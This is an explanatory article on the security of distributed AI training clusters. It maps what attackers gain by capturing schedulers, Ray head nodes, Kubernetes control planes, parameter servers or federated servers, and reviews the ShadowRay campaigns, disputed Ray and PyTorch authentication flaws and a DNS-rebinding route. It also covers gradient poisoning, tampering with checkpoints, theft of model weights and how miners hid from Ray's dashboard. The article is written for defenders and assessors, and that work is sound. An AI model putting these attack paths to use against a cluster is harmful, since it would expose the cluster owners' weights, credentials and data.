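# Compromised master nodes in distributed AI training and the theft of data, credentials and model weights

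## How distributed training works and what the coordinating node does

Distributed training means training one AI model on many machines at once. Large language models need it because their weights (the numbers a model learns) and the working data that training produces are together far too large for the memory of a single graphics processor (GPU). *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes running an NVIDIA model with two trillion weights on 12,288 GPUs. The machines that carry out the computation are called workers. Any machine or service that assigns them work or collects their results is a coordinator, which older texts call the master node.

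In many clusters, one coordinator has the authority to run code on every other machine. Slurm, an open-source job scheduler for Linux clusters, has a central manager that assigns work to the other machines, each of which runs a background program that waits for work, executes it and reports back. SchedMD's *Overview* of Slurm compares that program to a remote shell, which lets a user run commands on a machine from elsewhere. Ray is an open-source framework for spreading Python programs over a cluster. According to its *Security* page, anybody who can reach Ray's job services over the network can execute arbitrary code on the cluster. Since version 2.52.0, operators have been able to require a secret token from callers, but Ray's developers tell them to use it in addition to network isolation, not as a substitute.

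An attacker who takes over such a machine can therefore start programs on all the others, which handle the training data and the partly trained model. How much of either the attacker can access depends on how the cluster divides its work.

### One training step

In each training step, every worker reads its portion of a batch (a small selection from the training set), usually from storage that the whole cluster shares. It runs those examples through the model, measures the error, then works backwards through the model to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error on those examples. The workers combine their gradients, normally by averaging them, and the result determines how each weight changes.

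Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, describe an update that amounts to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \bar{g}, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_b}{b}$$

where $w_{\text{old}}$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ stand for all the weights before and after the step, $b$ for the number of examples in the batch, $g_1$ to $g_b$ for the slope of the error on each example, and $\bar{g}$ for the average of those slopes. The slope points towards more error, hence the minus sign. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that keeps each change modest. Large runs mostly use more elaborate rules, such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. Engineers call that bookkeeping the optimizer state, and it can take up more room than the weights themselves.

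The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer state. If a worker fails, the standard launcher for PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building and training models, kills all the surviving workers and starts again. PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* (2026) therefore advises users to set how often they checkpoint by how much work they can tolerate losing. Because a checkpoint outlasts the training step and often the job, it is a different kind of target from weights in a GPU's memory.

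The tool in PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) lets all the workers save a checkpoint in parallel and produces at least one file per process. *Getting Started with Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2)* (Feng, Constable and Mao, 2022) also shows a simpler method, in which the processes pool their pieces and one of them copies the complete model into its machine's ordinary memory. At that point one machine in the cluster holds the whole model, which is then saved as a single file.

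### Dividing the work among four workers

In a toy example, four workers together train a single-layer model on a batch of eight examples. The model's weights form a table with four rows.

Under data parallelism, each of the four workers keeps a full copy of the model, all four rows, and handles two of the eight examples. A thief can therefore steal the whole model from any one of them. Suppose one weight is 5.0 and the workers compute gradients for it of 1, 3, 2 and 6. The average is 3, so with a learning rate of 0.1, every worker subtracts 0.3 and gets 4.7. The workers don't need to send each other the new weights. As PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) explains, the copies stay identical because they start from the same state and apply the same averaged gradient at every step.

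Storing a full copy of the model on every machine wastes memory, and is impossible for a model with trillions of weights. Sharding splits the model so that each machine stores only a part. In the version that Feng and colleagues teach, fully sharded data parallelism, each of the four workers stores one of the layer's four rows, along with the gradient and optimizer state for that row. A worker needs the whole layer to process its two examples, so just before the computation the workers exchange rows, an operation called all-gather, and each briefly holds all four. They gather the rows again for the backward calculation. A second operation, reduce-scatter, then adds up the gradients for each row and sends each total to the worker that stores that row, which then updates it.

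Sharding a model does not protect its weights if one worker is compromised. The worker in this example holds only a quarter of the weights at rest, but over a complete step every layer of the model passes through its memory whole, one after another.

Tensor parallelism behaves differently. It splits the multiplication itself, so that each worker computes with its own part of the table and passes on intermediate results (activations) in place of weights. Fan and colleagues treat the two methods as settings of one scheme. If tensor parallelism splits a table $t$ ways, and sharding splits each of those parts a further $r$ ways, then a worker stores $1/(t \cdot r)$ of the table and assembles $1/t$ of it in order to compute. For four workers that gives:

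| Arrangement | Share a worker stores | Share it assembles to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, full copies | all | all |
| Fully sharded data parallelism ($t=1$, $r=4$) | one quarter | all, layer by layer |
| Mixed ($t=2$, $r=2$) | one quarter | one half |
| Tensor parallelism only ($t=4$, $r=1$) | one quarter | one quarter |

The three lower rows look similar in what a machine stores, but the amount that passes through it differs by a factor of four. Large runs divide the model further. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models, such as the NVIDIA model, contain many alternative blocks of weights called experts, and the cluster can keep each expert on particular GPUs and send the data to it. In a run that combines all of these methods, an ordinary worker may never handle more than a small part of the model.

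### Five kinds of coordinator

The scheduler is the oldest kind of coordinating node. Slurm's central manager keeps the queue of jobs, allocates machines to users and starts the work on them. A Ray cluster has exactly one head node. Ray's *Key Concepts* describes it as identical to the other workers except that it also runs the processes that manage the cluster: the service that adds and removes machines, the store of cluster-wide state, and the driver programs of users' jobs.

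Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs), divides the coordinating work among several services, together called the control plane. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an API server accepts requests, a database called etcd stores all of the API server's data, and a scheduler picks a machine for each new group of containers. An agent on each machine makes sure the containers run.

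A PyTorch job has its own coordinator while it runs. The processes first connect through a rendezvous service. PyTorch's *Rendezvous* (2021) describes how this service waits until enough machines have joined, fixes the list of participants, gives each process a number called its rank, and provides a shared store for the settings the processes need to find one another. The rank 0 process then sends its starting weights to the others. After that, it does much the same arithmetic as they do, and a restart can assign rank 0 to a different machine.

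The parameter server holds the current model. *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training* (Wan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic design, in which workers pull the weights from one or more servers, compute gradients on their local data and push the gradients back, and the servers update the weights. Konstantinidis and colleagues assume a single server that also owns the dataset and distributes it to the workers, so an attacker who took control of that machine would get the data as well as the weights.

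Federated learning keeps the training data with its owners, who may be hospitals, banks or people with phones. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a training round in which a server picks participants and sends them the current model, which they train on their own records. The server then averages the updates they return into a new master model. It never receives the records, but the updates can still reveal something about them.

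These coordinators are often layered. For example, when Ray is installed on Kubernetes, Ray nodes run as groups of containers, and a PyTorch job can run inside Ray. One cluster can easily contain three machines or services that someone might reasonably call the master, so "the master node was compromised" is an unclear description of an incident unless it identifies which one.

Coordinating nodes also differ in how much depends on them. According to Ray's *Node Fault Tolerance*, the entire Ray cluster fails if the head node fails, and the cluster-level data is lost unless the operator has already made the store of cluster state fault-tolerant. Slurm supports a backup manager, but anyone planning defences has to account for it as a second machine with the same authority.

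### Training without a parameter server

Most large training jobs now use all-reduce instead of a standalone parameter server. In this operation, every worker starts with its own numbers and ends with the combined result. In the example above, the four workers start with 1, 3, 2 and 6, and each ends with 12, which it divides by four. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) describes two equivalent ways to do this. A central server can add up the numbers and broadcast the sum, or the workers can perform a reduce-scatter and then an all-gather without a central server, which scales better.

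Wan and colleagues attribute the change to clusters of identical GPUs with fast links between them, where passing data around a ring of workers needed less bandwidth than using a central server. They also describe a partial return to parameter servers in post-training, when developers adapt a language model to follow instructions or perform particular tasks. Texts at this stage vary so much in length that synchronized workers can sit idle for up to half the time. Their remedy, tested on up to 32 GPUs, lets each worker fetch weights from its peers whenever it is ready, and it ran up to 36% faster than standard sharded training. Each worker acts as a small parameter server for its own shard, and other machines routinely read its weights without interrupting it.

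Both arrangements still need a scheduler. All-reduce determines how a group of workers combines its numbers, but something else must decide which machines belong to the group, start the processes and replace any machine that fails. PyTorch's launcher leaves replacing failed machines to a job manager above it. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that parameter servers concentrate trust, and that all-reduce reduces dependence on them but still requires authenticated group membership and secure transport.

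According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, its distributed features include no authorization, send messages unencrypted and run any workload they receive. The developers left out authorization and encryption for performance, and they intend the features for internal communication only. Any machine on the internal network, coordinator or not, can run code with the privileges of the user who started the job.

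In a modern cluster, the coordinating node typically directs the machines that hold the model and may hold none of it in its own memory. Investigators who examine only the files on a compromised coordinator will therefore miss most of the damage.

### Reachable, read and copied out

An attack can breach what computer security calls confidentiality or integrity. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can learn it. Integrity means that the information, or the program, remains as its rightful owners left it. A thief who copies a checkpoint breaches confidentiality without changing the file, while an intruder who inserts false numbers into the training breaches integrity and may learn nothing.

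An attacker can do the second kind of harm without controlling the coordinator. If the fourth worker in the example sends a gradient of 1,006 instead of the true value of 6, the average jumps from 3 to 253, and the weight goes from 5.0 to −20.3 in one step. Konstantinidis and colleagues cite a proof that no linear way of combining gradients, including averaging, can withstand even one hostile worker. Researchers have built many defences against such workers, but Konstantinidis and colleagues acknowledge that all of them assume the parameter server is reliable. These defences therefore offer no protection when the attacker has captured the server.

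For confidentiality, "exposed" can mean at least three things. An asset is *reachable* if an attacker could open it using the captured machine's network position and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens the machine can use). It has been *read* if a program under the attacker's control opened it, making its contents available to the attacker somewhere inside the cluster. It has been *copied out* if its contents left the cluster in any form. Copying an asset out requires reading it, and reading it requires being able to reach it, but an asset can be reachable without having been read, or read without having been copied out.

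The difference between having access to data and having stolen it depends mostly on the data's size. A cloud access key is a few dozen characters long, so an attacker who sees it on a screen has effectively taken it. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. An attacker could have access to all of it, and could even load the model on the cluster's own GPUs and query it, but would still have to move 4 terabytes across a network boundary that somebody may be monitoring.

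An attacker who wants to tamper with a checkpoint rather than steal it does not face that last obstacle. With write access, the attacker can change the checkpoint in place without sending anything out, so a clean record of outgoing traffic is evidence about theft but not about tampering.

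## Mapping what each coordinator can command

A coordinator that holds no data or weights can still give an attacker access to both. To trace that access, an assessor can draw a map of the cluster's machines, its accounts (including those that only programs use) and its stores of data, checkpoints and credentials. An arrow runs from A to B wherever A can run code on B, read from B or issue credentials for B. The assessor then follows the arrows from the coordinator to find what an attacker could reach.

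How far a path continues depends on the kind of arrow. An attacker who can run code on a machine can do whatever that code can do there, so the path continues along the machine's arrows. An attacker who can issue credentials for an account can act as that account, so the path continues along its arrows too. An attacker who can only read a folder gains just its contents, so the path ends there if the folder holds only training text. A password found in the folder goes on the map as a new item with its own arrows.

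Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in that followed a similar path through a LiteLLM gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to the AI models they use. The attackers ran code in the gateway, found its database login among its settings, and used it to copy model settings and access keys from the database. An assessor who listed only what was on the gateway machine would have missed most of the loss.

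Drawing the arrows on the map is harder than following them, because each arrow should show what a permission allows in practice, which is often more than its name suggests. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* gives several examples. Anyone who may create workloads in a namespace (a named compartment of a cluster) can also access the storage volumes and secrets (stored passwords and keys) that workloads there can use, and can act with the rights of any service account in it. Permission to list secrets also reveals their contents. One permission that looks read-only lets its holder run commands in every container on a machine.

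An attacker who controls the coordinator can reach everything on a path from it, but investigators need logs and network records to establish whether the attacker read any of it or copied it out.

### The five coordinators compared

In this table, "directly" covers what is on the captured machine or one arrow away from it.

| Coordinator | Directly | Through further steps | Not without another break-in |
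|---|---|---|---|
| Head node (Slurm, Ray) | Code on every worker; a list of jobs | Weights, data and credentials that the workers can open | Stores that check an identity the cluster cannot issue |
| Kubernetes control plane | Code on every machine in the cluster; all its secrets | Outside stores that those secrets open | Outside systems for which the cluster has no credential |
| PyTorch rendezvous or rank 0 machine | One worker's share of weights and data; a list of participants | Code on the job's other workers | The scheduler; jobs on separate networks |
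| Parameter server | The weights it holds; incoming gradients | The dataset, if the server distributes it | Code on workers that accept only numbers from it |
| Federated server | The current model; participants' updates | Guesses about the records behind the updates | The records themselves; participants' machines |

On a Slurm cluster, the central manager can have great authority over the other machines even when it has few privileges on its own. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* recommends running it under an ordinary service account. The program on each worker must run as root, the account with unlimited rights on a Linux machine, because it starts jobs for every user. It starts a job when it receives a credential signed by the manager, so an attacker who controls the manager can start jobs on all the workers. The attacker can also see which jobs are waiting, running or recently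 finished. To get the weights, the attacker must also run a job as a user who is allowed to open them.

A captured Ray head node exposes every job on its cluster, because Ray doesn't try to isolate jobs from one another or restrict what each developer can do. Ray's developers advise people who need isolation to run separate clusters, but those clusters can still share a cloud account. According to Ray's guide to Amazon's cloud, Ray nodes there have full permissions by default for S3, Amazon's storage service, and EC2, its service for renting machines. Ray's developers consider this a good default for trying the software. Unless someone narrows these permissions, the map needs arrows from the cluster to other teams' storage and machines in the same account. The guide also covers workers that can't find any cloud credentials, so an assessor has to check which machines have the role that grants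 these permissions.

For Kubernetes, the most sensitive part of the control plane is its database, etcd. Kubernetes' *11 ways not to get hacked* (2018) equates write access to etcd with root on the entire cluster. The scheduler looks in etcd for containers that have no machine yet and assigns them to one, so anyone who can add an entry can make the cluster run a program. Read access is nearly as dangerous, since etcd also stores the cluster's secrets. According to the current Kubernetes documentation, most clusters don't limit permissions within etcd, so any certificate it accepts, typically even one meant only for health checks, gives full read and write access. Kubernetes' audit log does not record this direct access. An ordinary worker has much less authority. An attacker who controls one can control its containers, but gets further only if those containers have access to credentials that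 work elsewhere.

The rendezvous service for a PyTorch job can run on any machine in the training cluster, and PyTorch suggests one with a fast connection. An attacker who captures that machine usually gets an ordinary worker and a list of the other participants. The attacker can then run code on those participants, but as noted earlier, so can anyone on another machine in the internal network. The starting weights that rank 0 sends out are worthless random numbers when the job trains a new model, but they are the existing model's weights when the job adapts one.

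Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who breaks into a parameter server may get the entire dataset or the entire model, while one who breaks into a worker may get only one or two portions of the data. The claim about the model is right if one server holds all the weights, but if several servers divide them, each server exposes only its own part. The claim about the data assumes that the server must read the whole dataset to divide it. If workers read their portions from shared storage, the server doesn't need to open the data.

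A parameter server also sends its workers numbers, not programs, so an attacker who controls it cannot automatically run code on the workers. This protection fails if the software exchanges Python objects in the pickle format, which can run code when loaded. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning library, warns users to make sure that nobody can tamper with the pickle data passed between workers.

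A federated server has the least authority of the five coordinators. Dang and colleagues note that conventional training often takes place within one organization, while federated learning connects parties that only partly trust each other. A hospital that joins a federation does not normally give the server's operator an account on its machines. If the federation uses secure aggregation, which combines encrypted updates without decrypting each one, individual updates can also stay hidden from the server. The model is much less well protected because, as Shen and colleagues point out, every participant receives it. A thief who wants only the model can take it from whichever participant has the weakest security.

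### An example with 64 workers

Suppose a model is split across 64 workers, each of which stores a different 1/64 of the weights and computes only with that share. A thief who breaks into workers one at a time needs all 64 to steal the model. The scheduler can start code on every worker, so a thief who breaks into the scheduler needs only that one break-in. If every worker instead holds a full copy, breaking into any one of them is enough, and breaking into the scheduler as well yields no more weights.

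Many real arrangements fall in between. The number of workers a thief needs depends on how much of the model each worker assembles in order to compute. In the earlier notation, tensor parallelism splits each table $t$ ways and sharding splits each part a further $r$ ways, and a worker assembles $1/t$ of the model over a full step. A thief who can watch a worker's memory for that long therefore needs only $t$ workers, each handling a different slice.

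With 64 workers and $t \cdot r = 64$, each worker always stores 1/64 of the weights. An attacker must break into 1 worker if $t = 1$, 8 if $t = 8$, and 64 if $t = 64$. "Sharded across 64 machines" could describe any of these clusters, so an assessor needs to know $t$ to judge how much a captured worker matters. Fewer break-ins are needed when several GPUs share a machine, because an attacker with full control of the machine can read all of their memory.

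Checkpoints can cancel the security benefit of splitting a model across workers. Workers often need access to the store where the job saves its checkpoints, and Ray's guide gives this as a reason for letting them write to S3. They must also read from the store to resume after a failure. If each worker's credential opens the whole store, an attacker who compromises one worker can steal a complete saved model, however small that worker's share of the live one, and would gain no advantage in stealing it by compromising the scheduler instead.

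### Testing the case for a single coordinator

A coordinator is a high-value target because it commands all the workers, stores credentials, can see every job, and sends messages that other machines trust. An attacker who captures it doesn't have to break into everything else.

The best evidence about credentials comes from Microsoft, which found the same concentration of access in three AI systems that attackers had broken into. These were the LiteLLM gateway, RAGFlow (which lets language models look things up in documents) and Kestra (which runs automated workflows). On Kestra, the attackers used the tool's access to the container software to inspect the settings of other containers, which often include credentials. They altered RAGFlow to send them any new model-provider keys that customers entered. They also used two of the three systems to mine cryptocurrency. None of the three was a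 training cluster, and Microsoft describes thefts of credentials and settings, not weights. The cases show that attackers value such systems for their keys and computing power, but they are weak evidence about where someone would go to steal a model.

The coordinator can command the workers, but in some clusters it shares that power with every other machine. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* tells administrators to put the same cryptographic key on the manager and all the workers. It warns that users with root access on a machine from which they submit jobs could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. An attacker with root on a worker should be able to do the same. An ordinary job doesn't run as root and can't read a properly protected key file, so the remaining barrier between running a job and controlling the cluster is inside each worker.

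Every node and client in a Ray cluster uses the same secret token, which does not expire. From version 2.61, Ray requires this token on all clusters unless the operator turns the feature off. By default, the token is in a plain text file that any program running as the same user can read, so code on one worker can usually obtain the credential that opens the head node's services.

With these defaults, an attacker who already controls a worker gains the most from capturing the coordinator on a Kubernetes cluster, where a worker has limited rights of its own. The gain is smaller with Slurm and very small with Ray. An operator can change that order, for example by giving Kubernetes workers powerful service accounts.

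XGBoost's workers, like PyTorch's, don't authenticate one another, so any machine on the internal network can send them messages they will accept. The fact that workers trust the coordinator's traffic is therefore a poor reason to single it out.

A view of all jobs is more useful to an attacker on a shared cluster than on one built for a single training run, because the attacker can use it to find the one valuable model among hundreds of experiments and wait until it is finished.

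Storage with its own access checks also weakens the argument, but often less than its owners expect. If the storage blocks the coordinator but allows the workers, an attacker who controls the coordinator can run code on a worker and read the data from there. Many shared file systems grant access based on user ID, and an attacker who can start Slurm jobs as any user can choose an ID that has access. A check works against a compromised coordinator only if it depends on something the coordinator can neither command nor issue, such as approval from a second person.

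Other systems may have control over the coordinator. In a rented cluster, a cloud administrator account can usually change every machine's permissions, copy the disks and replace the coordinator. An identity provider, a service that verifies users' identities when they log in, can have similar power. For example, Kubernetes can accept logins through a provider such as Dex, and whoever controls that provider may be able to log in as an administrator. Ray can leave access decisions to Kubernetes roles, which gives the Kubernetes control plane control over the Ray head node.

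An assessor should therefore map what can control the coordinator as well as what it can control. If the attackers came in through a cloud administrator account, rebuilding the coordinator won't remove them, and they may have stolen things that the coordinator could never reach.

### Training without a central coordinator

All-reduce only partly removes the dependence on a coordinator, because the workers still need a rendezvous service. PyTorch uses either a small store running on one of the machines or a separate etcd database. Some person or service must also decide who belongs to the group and issue the credentials that prove membership, so a map of authority has an arrow from that issuer to every member.

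In a more radical version, independent participants, such as small research groups, pool their computers over the internet, and each administers its own machines. If the shared software accepts only training data and numbers, a break-in at one participant need not let the attacker run code on the others' machines or reach their passwords and files. This is safer than a cluster in which one head node can run anything on every machine.

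The participants bring risks of their own, however. A single participant can spoil the model by sending false updates. Dang and colleagues also list free riders and parties that pose as many participants at once to gain influence. Common defences against false updates either repeat some of the work or pass all the updates through a trusted server, which brings the coordinator back.

Keeping the weights secret is even harder in decentralized training. If each participant trains a full copy, a thief can get the weights just by joining. The participants can split the model so that nobody assembles the whole, but then each depends on the others' intermediate results, and several who collude can combine their parts. Decentralized training makes sense for groups that want to share a model while keeping control of their own machines and records. It suits a company whose most valuable asset is the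 model less well, because it puts the weights on more machines, many of which the company doesn't control.

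## Judging how an attacker could take over a coordinator

A map of authority shows what an attacker gains by capturing a coordinator. How easily an attacker could capture it depends on whose commands it accepts and what protects it. Some coordinators run a job for anyone who can connect to them. Others have management software with a flaw that lets strangers bypass its checks. On a shared platform, the coordinator relies on barriers around each customer's training job, which a job may get through. Every coordinator also accepts commands from its administrators, so a dishonest administrator or a thief with an administrator's password can control it.

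### The ShadowRay campaigns

The best-documented way for an attacker to take over a coordinator is through Ray's job interface, which developers use to send programs to the head node over the network. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was sending them. Security researchers reported this in late 2023 along with four other flaws. Ray's developers fixed those four but disputed that the missing check was a flaw. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2023-48022.

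Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, reported in March 2024 that attackers had been using the open interface for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters at organisations including universities, medical and biopharma companies, cryptocurrency businesses and video analytics firms. The oldest trace was a remote shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on a machine, opened on 5 September 2023, before the flaw became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, gives similar dates and sectors, but it isn't independent confirmation because its only source is Oligo's report.

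The attackers mostly wanted the hardware, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. One of their accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool. Oligo Security estimated that the computing power at risk was worth almost a billion dollars, based on rental prices of up to $858,480 a year per machine. This total equals the cost of renting about 1,160 of the most expensive machines for a year and doesn't measure the victims' losses.

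The researchers also found many secrets on the machines, including private keys for logging in to other machines, passwords for production databases, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack, Stripe (a payment company) and Hugging Face (a site where developers share models). Some of the Hugging Face tokens would have let an attacker overwrite a company's published models. On one cluster, the program that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator rights over Kubernetes itself, so the map for that cluster needs an arrow from the Ray head node to the Kubernetes control plane.

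Oligo's researchers found a second campaign in early November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attribute it to different attackers, who used the name IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024. They kept their attack programs on the code-sharing site GitLab. GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and by 10 November they were using GitHub instead. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account within two hours.

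This campaign showed how much authority a head node has. The attackers submitted a job that asked Ray for a list of every live machine in the cluster, then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on each one, without needing another flaw or a password for the other machines. One of the clusters they captured had more than a thousand machines. They also used captured clusters to search the internet for other open Ray servers, so the campaign spread from one victim to the next.

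The attackers tried to stay hidden. Their programs used about 60% of a cluster's processors and had names resembling those of operating system components. On one cluster with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, a miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use, so an operator relying on the dashboard would have missed it. Several criminal groups were competing for the same clusters and shutting down each other's miners, so an assessor who finds one intruder on an open head node should expect others.

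The two reports list many things the attackers could have taken, but give evidence of theft for far fewer. The password hashes in the table are scrambled passwords, which a thief can try to crack at leisure.

| Campaign | Observed | Present on the machines, with no evidence of theft |
|---|---|---|
| First (reported March 2024) | Mining; remote shells; theft of password hashes | Database passwords; login keys; tokens for outside services; models in use |
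| Second (reported November 2025) | Mining; remote shells; theft of database credentials; attacks on websites; spread to other clusters | Cloud credentials and tokens; model files; a 240 GB archive of code, models and datasets |

The stolen database credentials gave full control of a MySQL database that a production application used. The evidence about models is weaker. Lumelsky and Elbaz found model weight files on some machines and write that attackers "could steal them". The 240 GB archive was on a network drive that one captured server could open, and they describe it as exposed. The attackers could reach the models and datasets, but the report has no evidence that they read them or copied them out. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* goes beyond what Oligo's researchers documented when it describes ShadowRay as a campaign that extracted whole repositories of source code and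 models from compromised systems.

Nor does the report rule out theft. One remote shell stayed open for 22 hours, and Ray's job history would show the job that opened it but not what someone typed in it afterwards. At 24 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, 22 hours is enough to send 240 GB. (A caption adds that the archive would unpack to petabytes. That is hard to believe, since it implies compression by a factor of more than 4,000, and model weights barely compress.)

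### What counts of exposed servers leave out

Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The figure comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and includes honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't estimate how many of the servers are honeypots, and they say only that "a portion" are vulnerable or already compromised. The size of the increase is also unclear, because one caption describes it as tenfold, but growth from a few thousand to more than 230,000 would be far larger. The figure is a useful sign that many operators ignore Ray's instructions, but it isn't a count of victims, and Oligo has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

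Internet scans also can't find clusters on properly isolated networks, whether or not someone has broken into them. Oligo's reports have the same bias because they describe clusters that anyone could find and enter. Estimating how often attackers breach well-isolated clusters would require knowing how many such clusters exist and how many break-ins their owners have discovered, and neither the scans nor the reports include those numbers. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a company that finds an intruder on a private cluster can often keep quiet about it.

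An assessor can therefore use the ShadowRay campaigns to judge what happens to an open head node, but they are little help in estimating the risk to a closed one.

### The dispute over authentication

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, explains its position in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Ray is designed to run whatever program a user sends it. Anyone who can send requests to the dashboard can therefore already run programs, so a bug that lets them do so gives them no new power. In Anyscale's view, the security boundary is around the cluster, and its operator must keep untrusted machines outside. Anyscale had considered adding authentication, but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect the network.

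Bishop Fox, one of the firms that had reported the problem, treated it as a serious vulnerability that could let an attacker take over every machine in the cluster and possibly obtain its cloud credentials. It advised users not to expose Ray's services even to a local network, which is stricter than Anyscale's advice to keep out untrusted machines.

Critics also argued that operators didn't know what Anyscale expected of them. According to Oligo Security, Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged people to make the dashboard accept connections on every network the machine belonged to, and industry experts Oligo consulted had never heard of the job interface. The dispute also hid the problem, because many scanning tools skip flaws labeled "Disputed". NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, carries that label, so an operator could run a scan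 and see no warning about an open head node.

Anyscale and its critics agree that anyone who can reach the interface can run code, but they disagree about who should prevent that. Anyscale has a good point about authentication inside the cluster, since a password check does little to separate users who can all run any program they like. But the critics were right about authentication at the entrance, because the ShadowRay attackers were outsiders who submitted jobs with no credential, and even a simple check would have stopped most of them.

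Anyscale conceded in 2023 that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication. Two years later, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the secret token described earlier. Saglam called the feature "opt-out", but in Ray 2.52.0 operators had to turn it on. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* lists that default as a vulnerability with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

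Later versions of Ray are stricter, but the version number alone doesn't show whether a cluster is protected. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turned the token on by default for clusters on a single machine. Even then, an operator who starts a head node from the command line without first creating a token gets a warning and an unprotected cluster. Operators can also switch off the broader default in version 2.61. With the owner's permission, an assessor can send a harmless test job without a token from an office laptop and from an ordinary worker. This shows more reliably than a configuration file whether the head node accepts such jobs, and from which networks.

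PyTorch makes the same assumption as Ray, since its distributed features have no authorization either. Researchers have reported this as a vulnerability too, with similar results. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* records a way to run code through these features, but several parties dispute the report because they consider the behaviour intended. The catalogue rejected another report, CVE-2024-5480. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user asks about a scanner warning that persisted after they upgraded PyTorch. It said an attacker could use PyTorch to attack "master nodes that are starting distributed training". The reply suggests that the catalogue may have rejected the report because PyTorch's policy already limits these features to trusted networks.

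Ray and PyTorch differ mainly in who needs to connect. Developers often want to reach Ray's job interface from a laptop elsewhere, so they have a reason to open it to a wider network. PyTorch's connections link the machines in one job, and people rarely have a reason to use them from outside. An attacker is therefore more likely to enter through Ray and use PyTorch's openness to go further once inside.

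### Flaws in the software that manages the cluster

A controlled network offers less protection if the people on it also browse the web. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a malicious website or advertisement reach Ray through a developer's browser. Ray was designed to block requests from web pages by checking how the sender described itself, but in Firefox and Safari a page can change that description. The attack also uses DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's website name first points to its real address, then to a machine on the developer's side. The browser treats that machine as part of the website and lets the page communicate with it. The page could then submit a job to Ray on the developer's computer or on a private company network that the computer could reach.

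This flaw weakens Anyscale's argument that the security boundary belongs around the cluster. The developer's browser connects to the private network on the attacker's behalf, so a firewall that allows traffic from the developer's computer won't block the request. Requiring a token would help, because a hostile page could reach the job interface but wouldn't have the token.

The advisory rates the severity at 9.4. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it Important, one level below Critical, because the attack works only if a developer visits a page carrying the attack and the rebinding succeeds. Both ratings are reasonable, but Red Hat's reasoning carries less weight for a large organization, where an attacker needs only one of many developers to see a malicious advertisement.

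Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The Next Web reported that CISA gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, one of the shortest deadlines it sets. The listing confirms that attacks happened, but CISA doesn't publish how many there were or what the attackers took. It lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "unknown".

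An organization can easily miss an old copy of Ray. Responding to the listing, Anyscale told users to look for old versions in stored container images, in the machines that run automated software tests and in notebooks (interactive programming sessions) left running for months. It also advised developers who run Ray on their own computers to set the dashboard to accept connections only from the same computer, unless something else needs to reach it.

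A component of NVIDIA Base Command Manager, which sets up and runs GPU clusters, has lacked authentication, as Ray has. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0138* (2024), which NVIDIA filed, records that the flaw could let an attacker run code, gain higher privileges, read information and alter data. Its severity score is 9.8, the same as the catalogue gave Ray's missing authentication. GCVE (2024) lists 10.24.09 as the affected version and shows that CISA knew of no exploitation in November 2024.

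The two coordinators had the same kind of gap and the same severity score, but NVIDIA called its gap a vulnerability, while Anyscale called the one in Ray a design decision. The score is also a poor guide to the chance of an attack. Criminals exploited the gap in Ray for years, while the record for NVIDIA's product showed no attacks when it was published. This is probably in part because Ray is free and widely used, and many of its servers are easy to find from the internet. A severity score measures how bad an attack would be if an attacker could reach the software, so an assessor still has to find out who can reach it.

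Similar flaws were still appearing in 2026. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package* (2026) describes CVE-2026-27482, which let people without credentials delete jobs or shut down services through Ray's dashboard. Ray 2.54.0 fixed the flaw. An attacker who only deletes jobs doesn't learn anything, but can destroy days of training if the last checkpoint is old.

For this route, an assessor needs to know which management programs run on the coordinator, how long the operator takes to install a critical update, and who could reach those programs before then. An operator who updated Ray within a week of the November 2025 fix closed the browser route more than eight months before CISA's warning.

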